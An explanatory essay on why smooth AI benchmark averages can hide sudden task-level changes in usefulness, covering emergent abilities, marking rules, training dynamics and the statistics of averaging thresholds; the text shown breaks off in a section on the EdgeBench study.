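# How smooth AI benchmark averages can hide sudden changes in usefulness

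## What a benchmark average reports and what a user needs

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring a model's output. Developers and outside testers run a model on the whole set and publish one figure, usually the share of tasks it passed, which readers compare across models and years.

Suppose a benchmark has ten bookkeeping tasks, and each year's best model passes one more of them, in order. The score rises steadily from 10% in year one to 100% in year ten. A bookkeeper who only needs task seven, reconciling bank statements, gets no use from the models for the first six years, while the score climbs to 60%. In year seven the score rises by the usual ten points, but the best model goes from always failing her task to always passing it.

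*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a benchmark in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks, with ten scored episodes of each. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 out of 100. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. Neither it nor any other model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, all the models together left five dishes in the rack. The score of 71.0 would not help a household that wanted its laundry done, because nobody could tell from it which tasks the model could do and which it couldn't.

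Astra's score of 71.0 includes partial credit, so it is not a pass rate. Astra fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes and earned an average of roughly 26 points for each failed one. Partial success may be worth something to a user when a row of plants is half watered, but probably not when a melody ends on the wrong notes.

### Tasks, bars and thresholds

The bookkeeper's story assumes that a model either always passes a task or never does. We need a few more terms to describe a model that passes a task only some of the time.

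A task is one specified piece of work with its own marking rule. Models generate their answers partly at random, so the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. It therefore makes sense to track the success rate, the share of attempts that pass, on one task or a group of them. The aggregate score is the average result over all tasks in a benchmark. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the US standards agency's guidance on the statistics of AI testing, describes the usual figure as the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items. NIST adds that people use this number to answer two questions, how well a model does on these particular items and how well it would do on the wider population of items like them, but the bookkeeper is asking a different question.

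Whether an output passes depends on the quality required. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study from the MIT FutureTech group by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), experienced workers graded model outputs for realistic work tasks from 1 to 9. A grade of 4 to 6 means the output helps but needs editing, 7 means it is just good enough to use as delivered, 8 means it matches an average worker's output, and 9 means it is better than that. Across all models and tasks, 60% of outputs reached 7 and 27% reached 9. Raising the required grade from 7 to 9 therefore cuts the success rate of the same outputs by more than half, and a user's required grade can be anywhere on the scale.

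Here, capability means a single number for a model's overall ability. The research group Epoch AI estimates it indirectly by fitting results from dozens of benchmarks together. Its paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares the estimate to a chess player's Elo rating. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150.

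A model's success rate on a task generally rises with its capability, from almost never passing to almost always passing. The task threshold is the capability at which a model passes half the time. A task is steeper if it takes less extra capability to go from mostly failing to mostly passing. Two tasks can have the same threshold but very different steepness. Suppose both have a threshold of 140 on Epoch's scale, but the success rate rises from 10% to 90% between 138 and 142 on one task and between 110 and 170 on the other. On the steep task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would almost always fail and GPT-5 would almost always pass. On the shallow one, they would pass about a third and two thirds of the time, respectively, so a user upgrading from one to the other would notice a modest improvement.

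Squeezing a model into one number loses a good deal, as Epoch concedes in calling the assumption "over-simplified". A specialised model can get a low index value and still be excellent in its own field. Researchers call the unevenness jaggedness, and Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, put figures on it for two Google models of 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro stood about two standard deviations above the average of strong human contestants on a mathematics competition, and one standard deviation below the human average on a set of visual puzzles. Its average over the two was about half a standard deviation above the human level, which describes neither. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, raised that average by 0.89. Nearly all of the rise came from the puzzles, where accuracy went from 41% to 75%. Somebody who used the model for competition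 mathematics would have seen a much smaller change than the average implied, and somebody who used it for the puzzles a much larger one. (Two tasks is of course a toy profile, and Morris and colleagues offer it only to illustrate their method.)

### Attempt, task, benchmark, job

People who argue about whether AI progress is smooth or abrupt are often talking about different measures of progress, so it helps to ask which one they mean.

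A single attempt at a task either passes or fails. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) models each attempt as a draw from the task's success probability, and the tasks as draws from a larger population of tasks. One recorded pass is therefore weak evidence of how often the task will succeed. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet model attempted each of 87 tasks five times. It passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of those every time. Anyone who had seen one of the other 12 work and built a routine around it could expect failures.

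On a single task, the success rate can rise gradually or steeply as models improve. How useful a given rate is also depends on the user. If a model has a 70% success rate on a task and makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 97%, which is very good for a user who can recognise a good answer at a glance. The chance that all three pass is 34%, which matters to someone who sends the work out unchecked.

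An average score can stay the same while results on individual tasks change. On *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 555 tasks in simulated business software, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 tasks in each of two rounds. Thirty tasks had different results in the second round, so 15 must have gone from pass to fail and 15 from fail to pass. Over three rounds its average was 85.5%, but it passed only 78.2% of the tasks every time. Equal averages can also come from different patterns of failure. NIST describes two sets of questions on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%, one about reading small tables and the other about whether a logical argument is valid. On the tables, the models' results varied less between attempts at the same question and more between questions, so a user could in principle learn which questions the models answer reliably. On the logic questions,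 more of the failures came from models answering the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next.

The last level is a person's job, where AI is useful if handing over a task saves time. *Management as AI superpower*, an essay in business-school professor Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, bases this decision on how long the task takes the person, how likely the AI is to meet that person's standard on a given attempt, and how long it takes to request, wait for and check the output. If a task takes an hour by hand and checking the AI's version takes half an hour, delegating makes sense only at a high success rate. If the task takes ten hours and checking still takes half an hour, delegating may save time even after several failed drafts. Each task and user therefore has a break-even success rate, above which delegating takes less time than doing the work by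 hand. This rate need not be near 50%, so a task may become worth delegating before or after the AI reaches the task threshold. A smooth rise in success rate can still change a person's habits suddenly when it passes the break-even rate. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) proves a version of this for a rational worker choosing between manual work, checked delegation and unchecked delegation.

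### Predictability and surprise

The question took roughly its present form in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic. Researchers had already established scaling laws for language models. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls along a very regular curve as developers add computing power, training data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) in the right proportions. Lower loss also tends to go with better average results across many tasks. Ganguli and colleagues called this combination smooth general capability scaling. They contrasted it with abrupt specific capability scaling, in which performance on one task can stay near zero through a long run of ever larger models and then rise sharply.

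The main example is three-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3. Every version below 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version got 80%. Plotted against model size, accuracy stays nearly flat and then rises sharply.

The result is striking but coarse. The last version is thirteen times the size of the one before it, with no model in between, so the data can't show whether the ability appeared within a narrow range of sizes or built up across the whole gap. The distinction would not have mattered to a user, who could only choose among the models that existed, but it matters a great deal to a forecaster.

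The paper's other two examples are weaker evidence about single tasks. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored under 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gets 25%, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. But MMLU is itself an average over questions from dozens of subjects. In the programming example, the share of generated programs that solved a problem rose from 6% to 13% as a Google model roughly doubled in size. That was a faster gain than at smaller sizes, but a programmer using the larger model would still have thrown away about seven of every eight programs.

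Ganguli and colleagues argue that a model's general performance can scale smoothly while its performance on a specific task changes abruptly, because any one task is a tiny slice of everything the model can output. They compare specific tasks to daily weather, which is harder to predict than seasonal averages. They say it is unclear when or why the abrupt changes occur, and they add in a footnote that smooth general scaling does not imply smooth scaling on any particular task.

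According to the paper, a developer cannot know in advance which search queries a bigger model will improve or which applications built on it will succeed. But its revenue comes from a broad average over all of them, so it can invest based on the smooth curve. The bookkeeper cannot rely on that average because she needs the model for only one task.

### Crashing waves or rising tides

There are two competing explanations for a smooth aggregate score, which Mertens and colleagues call "crashing waves" and "rising tides." In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on one narrow set of tasks, then on the next. Individual tasks have steep thresholds at different capability levels, which averaging hides. In a rising tide, success rates increase gradually on nearly every task at the same time, so the average is smooth too.

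The aggregate score does not distinguish these cases. If each of the ten bookkeeping tasks instead had a 10% success rate in year one, rising ten points each year, the expected score would still be 10%, 20%, 30%, and so on. In year five, the score is 50% in both versions, but in the wave version five tasks always pass and five always fail, while in the tide version each task passes on half of all attempts. Running every task many times and publishing the results for each one would show the difference.

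Suppose delegation becomes worthwhile for the bookkeeper once the success rate passes 45%. Under the rising tide, she starts handing over bank statements in year five, two years earlier than under the crashing wave, and four years of improving results on her own task have let her see the change coming. Under the wave, results on her task give her no warning, and although the benchmark average rises, she can't tell from it that task seven is next.

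In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) from the evaluation group METR found that success falls steeply as software tasks get longer, which fits the wave picture. Mertens and colleagues found a much flatter relationship across thousands of text-based tasks from ordinary occupations. They treat waves and tides as two ends of a continuum, so different kinds of work may well fall at different points along it, and a result about debugging code may not carry over to work on bank statements.

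## Why success on a single task can rise quickly

The wave picture depends on tasks with steep thresholds, where a small gain in capability takes a model from mostly failing to mostly passing. A threshold may be steep because the task has many steps that all have to go right, because the scoring gives no credit for a near miss, or because the network abruptly learns part of what the task requires during training. The resulting jumps can look identical on a chart, but they differ in how much warning people get.

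### Chains of steps

Suppose the bookkeeper's bank statement has 50 entries to match, and one wrong match leaves the books wrong. If the model matches each entry correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole statement right with probability p^50. For a task of n steps, the formula is p^n. At p = 95% the model gets 8% of statements right, at 99% it gets 61% right, and at 99.9% it gets 95% right. A developer tracking single entries would measure the improvement from 95% to 99% as four points, but it gives the bookkeeper a tool that gets most statements right instead of one that gets most of them wrong.

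The rise in task success is less sudden than it looks, because raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% removes four of every five errors. When the error rate per step, ε, is small, p^n is close to e^(−nε), so success depends on the expected number of errors in the task, nε. To go from 10% to 90% success on a 50-step task, a model has to cut its error rate per step from about 4.5% to 0.2%, roughly a factor of 21. A 500-step task needs nearly the same factor, starting from 0.46%. If the error rate halved every year, the rise would take about four and a half years for either task, and it would start a little over three years later for the longer one. If the error rate halved every two months, the rise would take nine months. Adding steps therefore delays the rise more than it steepens it. The number of steps explains well why success stays near zero for a long time while accuracy per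 step improves, but a rise within months also requires the error rate to fall quickly.

Someone who knew p, n and the trend in p could in principle predict the rise. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) points out that in practice this is often impossible, because nobody may know how to break a real task into simpler, predictable parts before someone has solved it.

The formula also assumes that every error ruins the whole task, but many errors can be caught and fixed. Suppose a check flags every wrong match and the model gets one independent retry on each. Reliability per entry rises from 95% to 99.75%, and success on the whole statement rises from 8% to 88%. That is a bigger gain than cutting the error rate fivefold with no check. If the check catches only half of the wrong matches, success reaches just 26%. Whether a model can find its own mistakes, or a user can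 build in a test, can therefore matter as much as how reliable the steps are.

Mistakes are rarely independent. A model could average 95% per entry by getting every entry right on 19 of 20 statements and every entry wrong on the twentieth, a bad scan. It would then succeed on 95% of whole statements, compared with 8% if mistakes were independent and each statement had 50 entries. Steps also differ in difficulty. If 49 steps each succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds half the time, the whole task succeeds 48% of the time. Further progress on the task then depends mostly on the hard step, which may improve quickly or gradually.

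In a pure chain, where every step must succeed, doubling the number of steps squares the success rate, so 61% becomes 37%. METR's finding that success falls steeply as software tasks get longer fits this pattern reasonably well, but the much flatter relationship that the MIT group found for text-based office work does not. Perhaps an error is less likely to ruin a memo than a program, or perhaps a memo that takes twice as long to write does not have twice as many places where an error could ruin it.

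### Strict marking

The same formula was at the centre of a dispute over language models that began in 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. For evidence, they mostly plotted published scores against the computation used to train each model. In their arithmetic example, GPT-3's scores jump much as Ganguli and colleagues had described, and the scores of Google's LaMDA models do the same at 68 billion parameters.

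A test of word meaning called Word in Context is a strong example of how extrapolation can fail. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the network's design or the way they had trained it, and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM kept the same basic design and beat chance at 540 billion parameters. Extrapolating from the GPT-3 results would have given a flat line and missed this improvement.

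Wei and colleagues noted that scoring might be part of the explanation. If a long answer gets credit only when it matches the correct one exactly, a model can improve gradually without its score rising. On six of the tasks where scores jumped, they found that the loss was already improving among small models that still scored near chance. They did not think this fully explained the jumps, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the answer has no intermediate steps to credit.

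In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo assumed that loss per token (a token is a short piece of text, here a digit or so) falls smoothly as models grow, so the probability p of getting one token right rises smoothly. Under exact-match marking, an answer of n tokens is marked correct with probability p^n. Token edit distance instead counts how many tokens must be changed, added or deleted to correct the answer, and its expected value is about n(1 − p). For a five-token answer, as p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, while the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

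*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* tested four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only exact matches counted, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. Scoring the same outputs by edit distance, which gives partial credit for nearly correct answers, showed steady improvement instead. With exact match and many more test questions, every model, including the smallest, scored above chance. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a 100-question test. The difference between zero and one in a thousand is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't matter to someone who needs reliable arithmetic.

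Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks that produced many of the claimed jumps. Over 92% of those jumps appeared under just two marking rules: exact match, and a multiple-choice rule that gives 1 if the model rates the correct option as most likely and 0 otherwise. That share would be more informative alongside a count of how often BIG-Bench uses the two rules. Their test on LaMDA is stronger evidence. On tasks where LaMDA's score jumped under the multiple-choice rule, the jump disappeared when they scored the probabilities the model gave to each option. They also produced jumps in image-compressing networks whose error fell smoothly with size. When they counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff, the share of images reconstructed rose sharply with network size for some cutoffs.

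They wrote that some claimed jumps were artefacts of how answers were marked, but did not deny that language models could make abrupt jumps. They also said that the best marking rule may depend on what people want.

Wei points out in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for 37. Edit distance can also mislead when the answer is a sum of money, since a total that is £7,000 out and one that is £1 out can each have a single wrong digit. If a bookkeeper can only use a statement that balances, exact match measures how useful the model is to her, and the jump is real for her even if the loss improves smoothly. Windows on Theory compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle, whose jumping height grows steadily with training while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Partial credit is the better measure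 for someone who wants a draft to edit, and that user would have noticed the improvement much earlier.

So both sides can be right about arithmetic. A smooth underlying measure would still be very useful if people could use it to predict when the strict one will rise. Wei agrees, but had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could make that prediction. In Quanta Magazine's 2024 account of the dispute, *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li similarly objected that the mirage paper does not explain how to predict which measures will improve abruptly, or when.

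Some jumps also remain when the marking changes. Wei's example is transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss itself has a large kink and several partial-credit measures rise at the same model size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of up to 32 billion parameters on the same text and evaluated them on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, accuracy improved from the start as training loss fell. On the other four, two of school and professional exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, the probability that the model gave to the correct option showed the same threshold, so the marking rule cannot fully explain the jump.

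Du and colleagues found, however, that performance climbed gradually once loss fell below 2.2. A forecaster looking at models above that loss would have seen no sign of progress on those four sets, while a user following later models would have seen steady improvement.

The GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM scores come from models that no one would choose today, but researchers still disagree about the jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, takes a middle position, concluding that continuous measures smooth out some of the jumps but not others. Much of the later work has moved from comparing a handful of finished models to studying the training process, where researchers can take many more measurements.

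### Abrupt learning during training

Training adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps to reduce its loss on training text. The curve of average loss usually looks smooth. Researchers who suspect that the underlying learning is abrupt have to break down that average, which they have done by skill, by direction of change in the parameters, and by training run.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, supposed that a network's knowledge consists of discrete skills, which they call quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it. Some quanta help with far more text than others, and an efficiently trained network learns the most useful ones first. If the k-th most useful quantum matters for a share of text proportional to 1/k^(α+1), then after learning n of them the network still lacks skills for a share of text proportional to about 1/n^α.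 The loss above its floor shrinks in the same proportion. Each new skill arrives all at once, but there are so many of them, each with so small a share, that the total follows the smooth power law of the scaling laws. (The next section takes up how averaging does this in general.)

They first built a case where the model is true by construction. The data contained 500 small puzzles, each asking whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even, and some puzzles appeared much more often than others. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons on varying amounts of this data. Average loss fell smoothly, but each puzzle had a rough network size or amount of data below which the network failed and above which it succeeded. The networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency, most frequent first.

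Real language models fit this account less neatly. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens for the Pythia models, an openly published family ranging from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. For some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it improved at several. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call a prediction monogenic if it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on many. On their account, a task jumps if it needs one quantum or a few that arrive close together, and improves gradually if it needs many that arrive at different times. Sudden and gradual improvement would then lie on one scale, and a task's place on it would depend on how many skills it needs and how far apart they arrive.

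One weakness of the theory is that it now fits a gradual curve as well as an abrupt one. Michaud and colleagues say it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth throughout, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had one training run per size. Their direct search for the quanta was also very small. They grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters each one would adjust, using only the 19-million-parameter model because the method takes a lot of computation. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a numerical sequence. Group sizes fell off with rank at a slope of about −1.24, compared with the predicted −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which keeps the idea of discrete skills, reports that the quantization model also usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training.

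Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, addressed the problem of tokens that need several skills at once. Their method, POLCA, works in three stages:

- It picks out a set of directions in the space of all parameters, favouring those along which the loss curves most sharply.
- For each training example, it estimates how much of the change in loss at each stage came from movement along each direction.
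- It groups examples whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction, on the assumption that they share a skill.

Researchers tested POLCA, a method for grouping examples, on a three-layer network of 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves recovered which digit of the answer the network was producing, but not the skill of carrying a one. Only 51% of the examples in the purest group for carrying involved a carry, compared with 97% with POLCA. After the average loss had flattened, 36% of the POLCA groups still showed a breakthrough, while none of the groups from ordinary loss curves did. In a second network of 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, POLCA found grammatical skills such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

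These models are tiny, and Kangaslahti and colleagues say that larger ones would need a method that takes less compute and probably fewer saved copies of the network, which would make the signal less clear. Their breakthroughs also differ from changes a user would notice. In the examples they show, one contribution to the loss changes abruptly, but other contributions hide the change within a single prediction, so the ordinary loss on the same tokens stays smooth even before averaging over tasks. If that holds for large models, they could often learn ingredients abruptly while abrupt gains on whole tasks remain unusual.

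Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied a different average, taken over training runs. Two runs with the same data and network size still differ in their random seed, which sets things like the parameters' starting values. Researchers usually train one model per size, but Zhao and colleagues trained small networks on addition using 200 seeds at each size. The training sums had up to 35 digits, and the test sums had 40. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned to handle the longer sums and one that had not. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the average and the share of successful runs mostly rose continuously.

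This remained true when a continuous measure based on loss replaced exact match, so it isn't a product of the marking rule. The one sudden change came at a minimum capacity. No run succeeded below it, for instance with fewer than three layers, and the successful cluster appeared as soon as the networks reached it. Most runs at that size still failed, so someone with a single run per size could easily have put the minimum far too high.

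Repeatedly training large models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them further on a mix of news text and questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam benchmark. They repeated this 80 times for each mix. With 10% exam questions, the smaller model's runs formed two clusters. One scored close to 0% because it did not produce answers in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The larger model's runs all scored around that level or above it. Much of this jump therefore comes from learning to answer in the right format, which is a real but modest skill.

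A developer who can afford one run of its largest model gets one random draw from the two clusters, and its users get the resulting model. Forecasts of a jump in this kind of skill should therefore give the probability that the next model will have it. That probability may rise smoothly even though each model either has the skill or doesn't.

### Smooth progress within a run

Tasks on which performance jumps with model size can still improve gradually during training. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) tested copies of Meta's OPT models saved during training, in six sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. From 74 multiple-choice BIG-Bench tasks, they picked out six "breakthrough" tasks, on which the finished models improved suddenly with size. Accuracy on those six tasks grew smoothly during training, and the researchers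 report no abrupt change in any of the phenomena they examined.

This suggests that some of the well-known jumps appeared because researchers compared only a few finished models, without saved copies from training to fill in the gaps. But smooth improvement can still be fast. Accuracy on the six tasks rose steeply once the models' perplexity, a rescaled version of loss, fell below 8.

Xia and colleagues tested only multiple-choice tasks, which are closer to what the models do in training than writing a long answer is. The curves for individual tasks also fluctuated enough that they could hide a small step. Because they used a single family of models, they couldn't see the differences between seeds that Zhao and colleagues found. Still, models with up to 175 billion parameters are much better evidence about commercial systems than models with 40 million, so I would give the small networks'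 jumps less weight.

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that abilities can appear suddenly or gradually, sometimes in the same network. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes a single training run in which some features appeared suddenly and others gradually. The proposed explanation is that a network can learn a feature abruptly if single words reveal it, as with the sentiment of an adjective, but must learn it slowly if it depends on how several words combine. If that is right, most office tasks should tend to improve gradually, though nobody has tested this. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports that different points of grammar improved at different stages of training while the overall loss fell smoothly, and that for most of them a continuous measure changed during the same part of training as accuracy.

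Success on a task can also rise suddenly after slow changes inside a network. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually learned internal features that did not at first improve their answers, then abruptly mastered the task. A forecaster who could measure such features would have a warning that test scores don't give.

The order in which models learn skills may be an easier source of warning. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of nine open models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. They learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic late. They mostly learned tasks that combined two skills, such as putting a verb into its "-ing"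 form and then into capitals, after the component skills. The order was consistent only with a fixed accuracy threshold, and not when each model was measured against its own best score. The saved copies of the models were also about 20 billion tokens of training apart, too far to show whether the models learned each skill suddenly or gradually.

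## How averaging many tasks produces a smooth curve

The curve of benchmark scores over time depends only on where the task thresholds lie and how steeply success rises on each task, and quite different combinations of the two can give the same curve.

### The score as a count of thresholds

In the purest form of a crashing wave, a model always passes a task if its capability is above the task's threshold and always fails otherwise. Its score at capability c is therefore the fraction of tasks with thresholds below c. This is the cumulative distribution of the thresholds, written F(c). The slope of the curve at c is the density of the thresholds, meaning how closely they cluster around c. If 20 of 100 tasks have thresholds between 140 and 141, the score rises by 20 points as capability goes from 140 to 141, regardless of which tasks they are.

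The ten bookkeeping tasks had thresholds one year apart, so their average rises in a straight line. Ten tasks can come in about 3.6 million orders, and every order produces that same line. In a tenth of the orders, reconciling bank statements comes first and the bookkeeper has her tool in year one, while in another tenth it comes last and she waits until year ten.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to tasks a model passes only some of the time. Each question has a difficulty z, and s(z) is the model's success rate on questions of that difficulty. The score is the average of s(z) over the benchmark's questions, so it depends on both the model and how the designer distributed the questions across difficulties.

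The curve looks smoother when a benchmark has more tasks. Suppose the tasks' thresholds follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit, and capability rises by one unit a year. In the three months around the midpoint, a model passes about 10% of the thresholds. On a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, that is 100 tasks, give or take 10, and the curve looks smooth. With 100 tasks, the model passes 10, give or take 3, and the rise is still fairly even. With ten tasks, it passes one on average and none about a third of the time, so the published score could stay flat for three months and then rise by 10 or 20 points.

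Tasks don't have to count equally in the average. In the power law that Michaud and colleagues derived for training loss, each skill is weighted by how much text it affects. The arithmetic is the same as for a benchmark, but the distribution is different, so the smooth curve has a different shape.

### Tasks that improve gradually

One way to describe a task that improves gradually is to imagine that luck shifts the threshold a little on each attempt. The shift is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, and the attempt passes if capability exceeds the shifted threshold. For a task with threshold θ, the success rate at capability c is then

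Φ((c − θ) / s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, an S-shape that rises from 0 to 1. A small s makes the task steep and a large s makes it shallow.

Now let the thresholds themselves vary from task to task, following a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The aggregate score is the chance that a random attempt at a random task passes. The shifted threshold on such an attempt is the sum of two independent normal quantities, the task's own threshold and the luck. Such a sum is itself normal, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. So the average over all tasks is

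Φ((c − μ) / √(s² + σ²)).

The average has the same shape as the curve of a single task, only wider. (The normal distribution keeps the algebra short, but the variances add in the same way for other shapes, as long as all the tasks share one.)

A normal curve takes about 2.56 standard deviations to climb from 10% to 90%. If s = 0.1, σ = 1, and capability again rises by one unit a year, a single task makes that climb in 0.256 years, or about three months. The average has a standard deviation of √1.01, so it takes about 2.6 years. Someone whose task has its threshold exactly at the midpoint therefore sees its success rate go from 10% to 90% in the same three months that the benchmark average goes from 45% to 55%.

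Swapping the two values, so that s = 1 and σ = 0.1, leaves the average identical at every point because the sum of the squares is still 1.01. But each task's success rate now takes about 2.6 years to climb, and a user whose task is at the midpoint sees it rise from 45% to 55% in those three months, just as the average does. The table adds an intermediate case, with s and σ both at 0.71.

| | Steep tasks, spread thresholds | Equal | Shallow tasks, close thresholds |
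|---|---|---|---|
| s and σ | 0.1 and 1 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1 and 0.1 |
| One task, 10% to 90% | 3 months | 1.8 years | 2.6 years |
| Average, 10% to 90% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| Tasks between 10% and 90% when the average is 50% | 10% | 80% | All |
| Tasks with one pass and one fail in two attempts, at the same moment | 4% | 33% | 50% |

Measuring the aggregate curve more carefully cannot distinguish these three cases, because the curve depends only on s² + σ². But if all tasks share the same s, no task can improve more slowly than the average. When a benchmark goes from 10% to 90% in a year, each of its tasks must then have made that rise in a year or less.

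As the last row of the table shows, somebody with task-level results could tell the cases apart by having one model attempt each of a few hundred tasks twice. If almost every task gives the same result both times, the thresholds lie far apart compared with the width of a single climb. If the model scores 50% and passes half of the tasks on only one of the two attempts, the tasks are all moving together.

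In the middle column, the thresholds are only as spread out as a single task's climb is wide, and the average takes 1.4 times as long to climb as one task, a difference few users would notice. The ratio is √(1 + (σ/s)²), where σ is the spread of the thresholds and s is the width of each climb, so the average is ten times slower than its tasks only if the thresholds are about ten times as spread out as each climb. The wave account therefore requires tasks to climb at well-separated times, in addition to the reasons the previous section gave for why a single task might climb steeply.

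### When the average itself jumps

The average rises fast only if both s and σ are small. When both are 0.1, each task's score still takes three months to rise, and the average takes a little over four.

A benchmark's average can jump suddenly if many of its tasks share a requirement that models don't yet meet. Suppose 30 of 100 bookkeeping tasks start from a scanned document, and no model can read the scans. When a model learns to read them, it becomes able to do all 30 tasks at once, and if this happens at the midpoint, the score rises by about 31 points in three months instead of 10. The tasks may have nothing else in common. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with the Qwen models, the shared requirement was the answer format.

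Thresholds also crowd together when the questions are all of one kind. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) measures the difficulty of individual questions with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. The standard deviation of difficulty was only 0.19 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 0.29 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of a text. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the chart of models against questions had a clear diagonal pattern, as expected when difficulties are well spread and stronger models can answer harder questions. A benchmark with a narrow range of difficulties won't necessarily jump, because the chance of answering each question correctly may still rise gradually with ability. But a forecaster should expect less smoothing from BoolQ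 than from a benchmark that mixes many kinds of work.

Thresholds that cluster in one place usually leave a gap in another, and the average hardly moves as a model improves within that gap. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only on questions within a band of difficulty no wider than the largest gap between neighbouring questions in the benchmark, then in the worst case no statistical test on that benchmark can detect the gain, however many times testers run it. A new model could therefore become useful to someone whose work falls in the gap without its score changing.

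All of this assumes that capability grows steadily. If a developer releases a model a whole unit more capable than the last, the average in the worked example jumps from 50% to 84% in a day. The average therefore rises smoothly over calendar time only if releases are frequent and the tasks' thresholds are spread out.

### EdgeBench: jagged runs and a smooth average

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a July paper from ByteDance's Seed research group, is the largest recent demonstration of averaging. It tested agents, which are AI models that work through many steps with tools, on 134 long tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts had spent an average of 57 hours on the tasks for which the group recorded their effort. Each of five models made three 12-hour attempts at every task, and could submit work, receive feedback and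 try again during each attempt. Including some longer runs, the agents worked for about 38,000 hours in total.

The researchers plotted each run's best score so far, on a scale from 0 to 100, against the hours worked. Some of the single-task curves climb steadily, while others stay on a long plateau and then break through. The average over all 134 tasks is close to a smooth S-curve on a logarithmic time axis:

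S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β).

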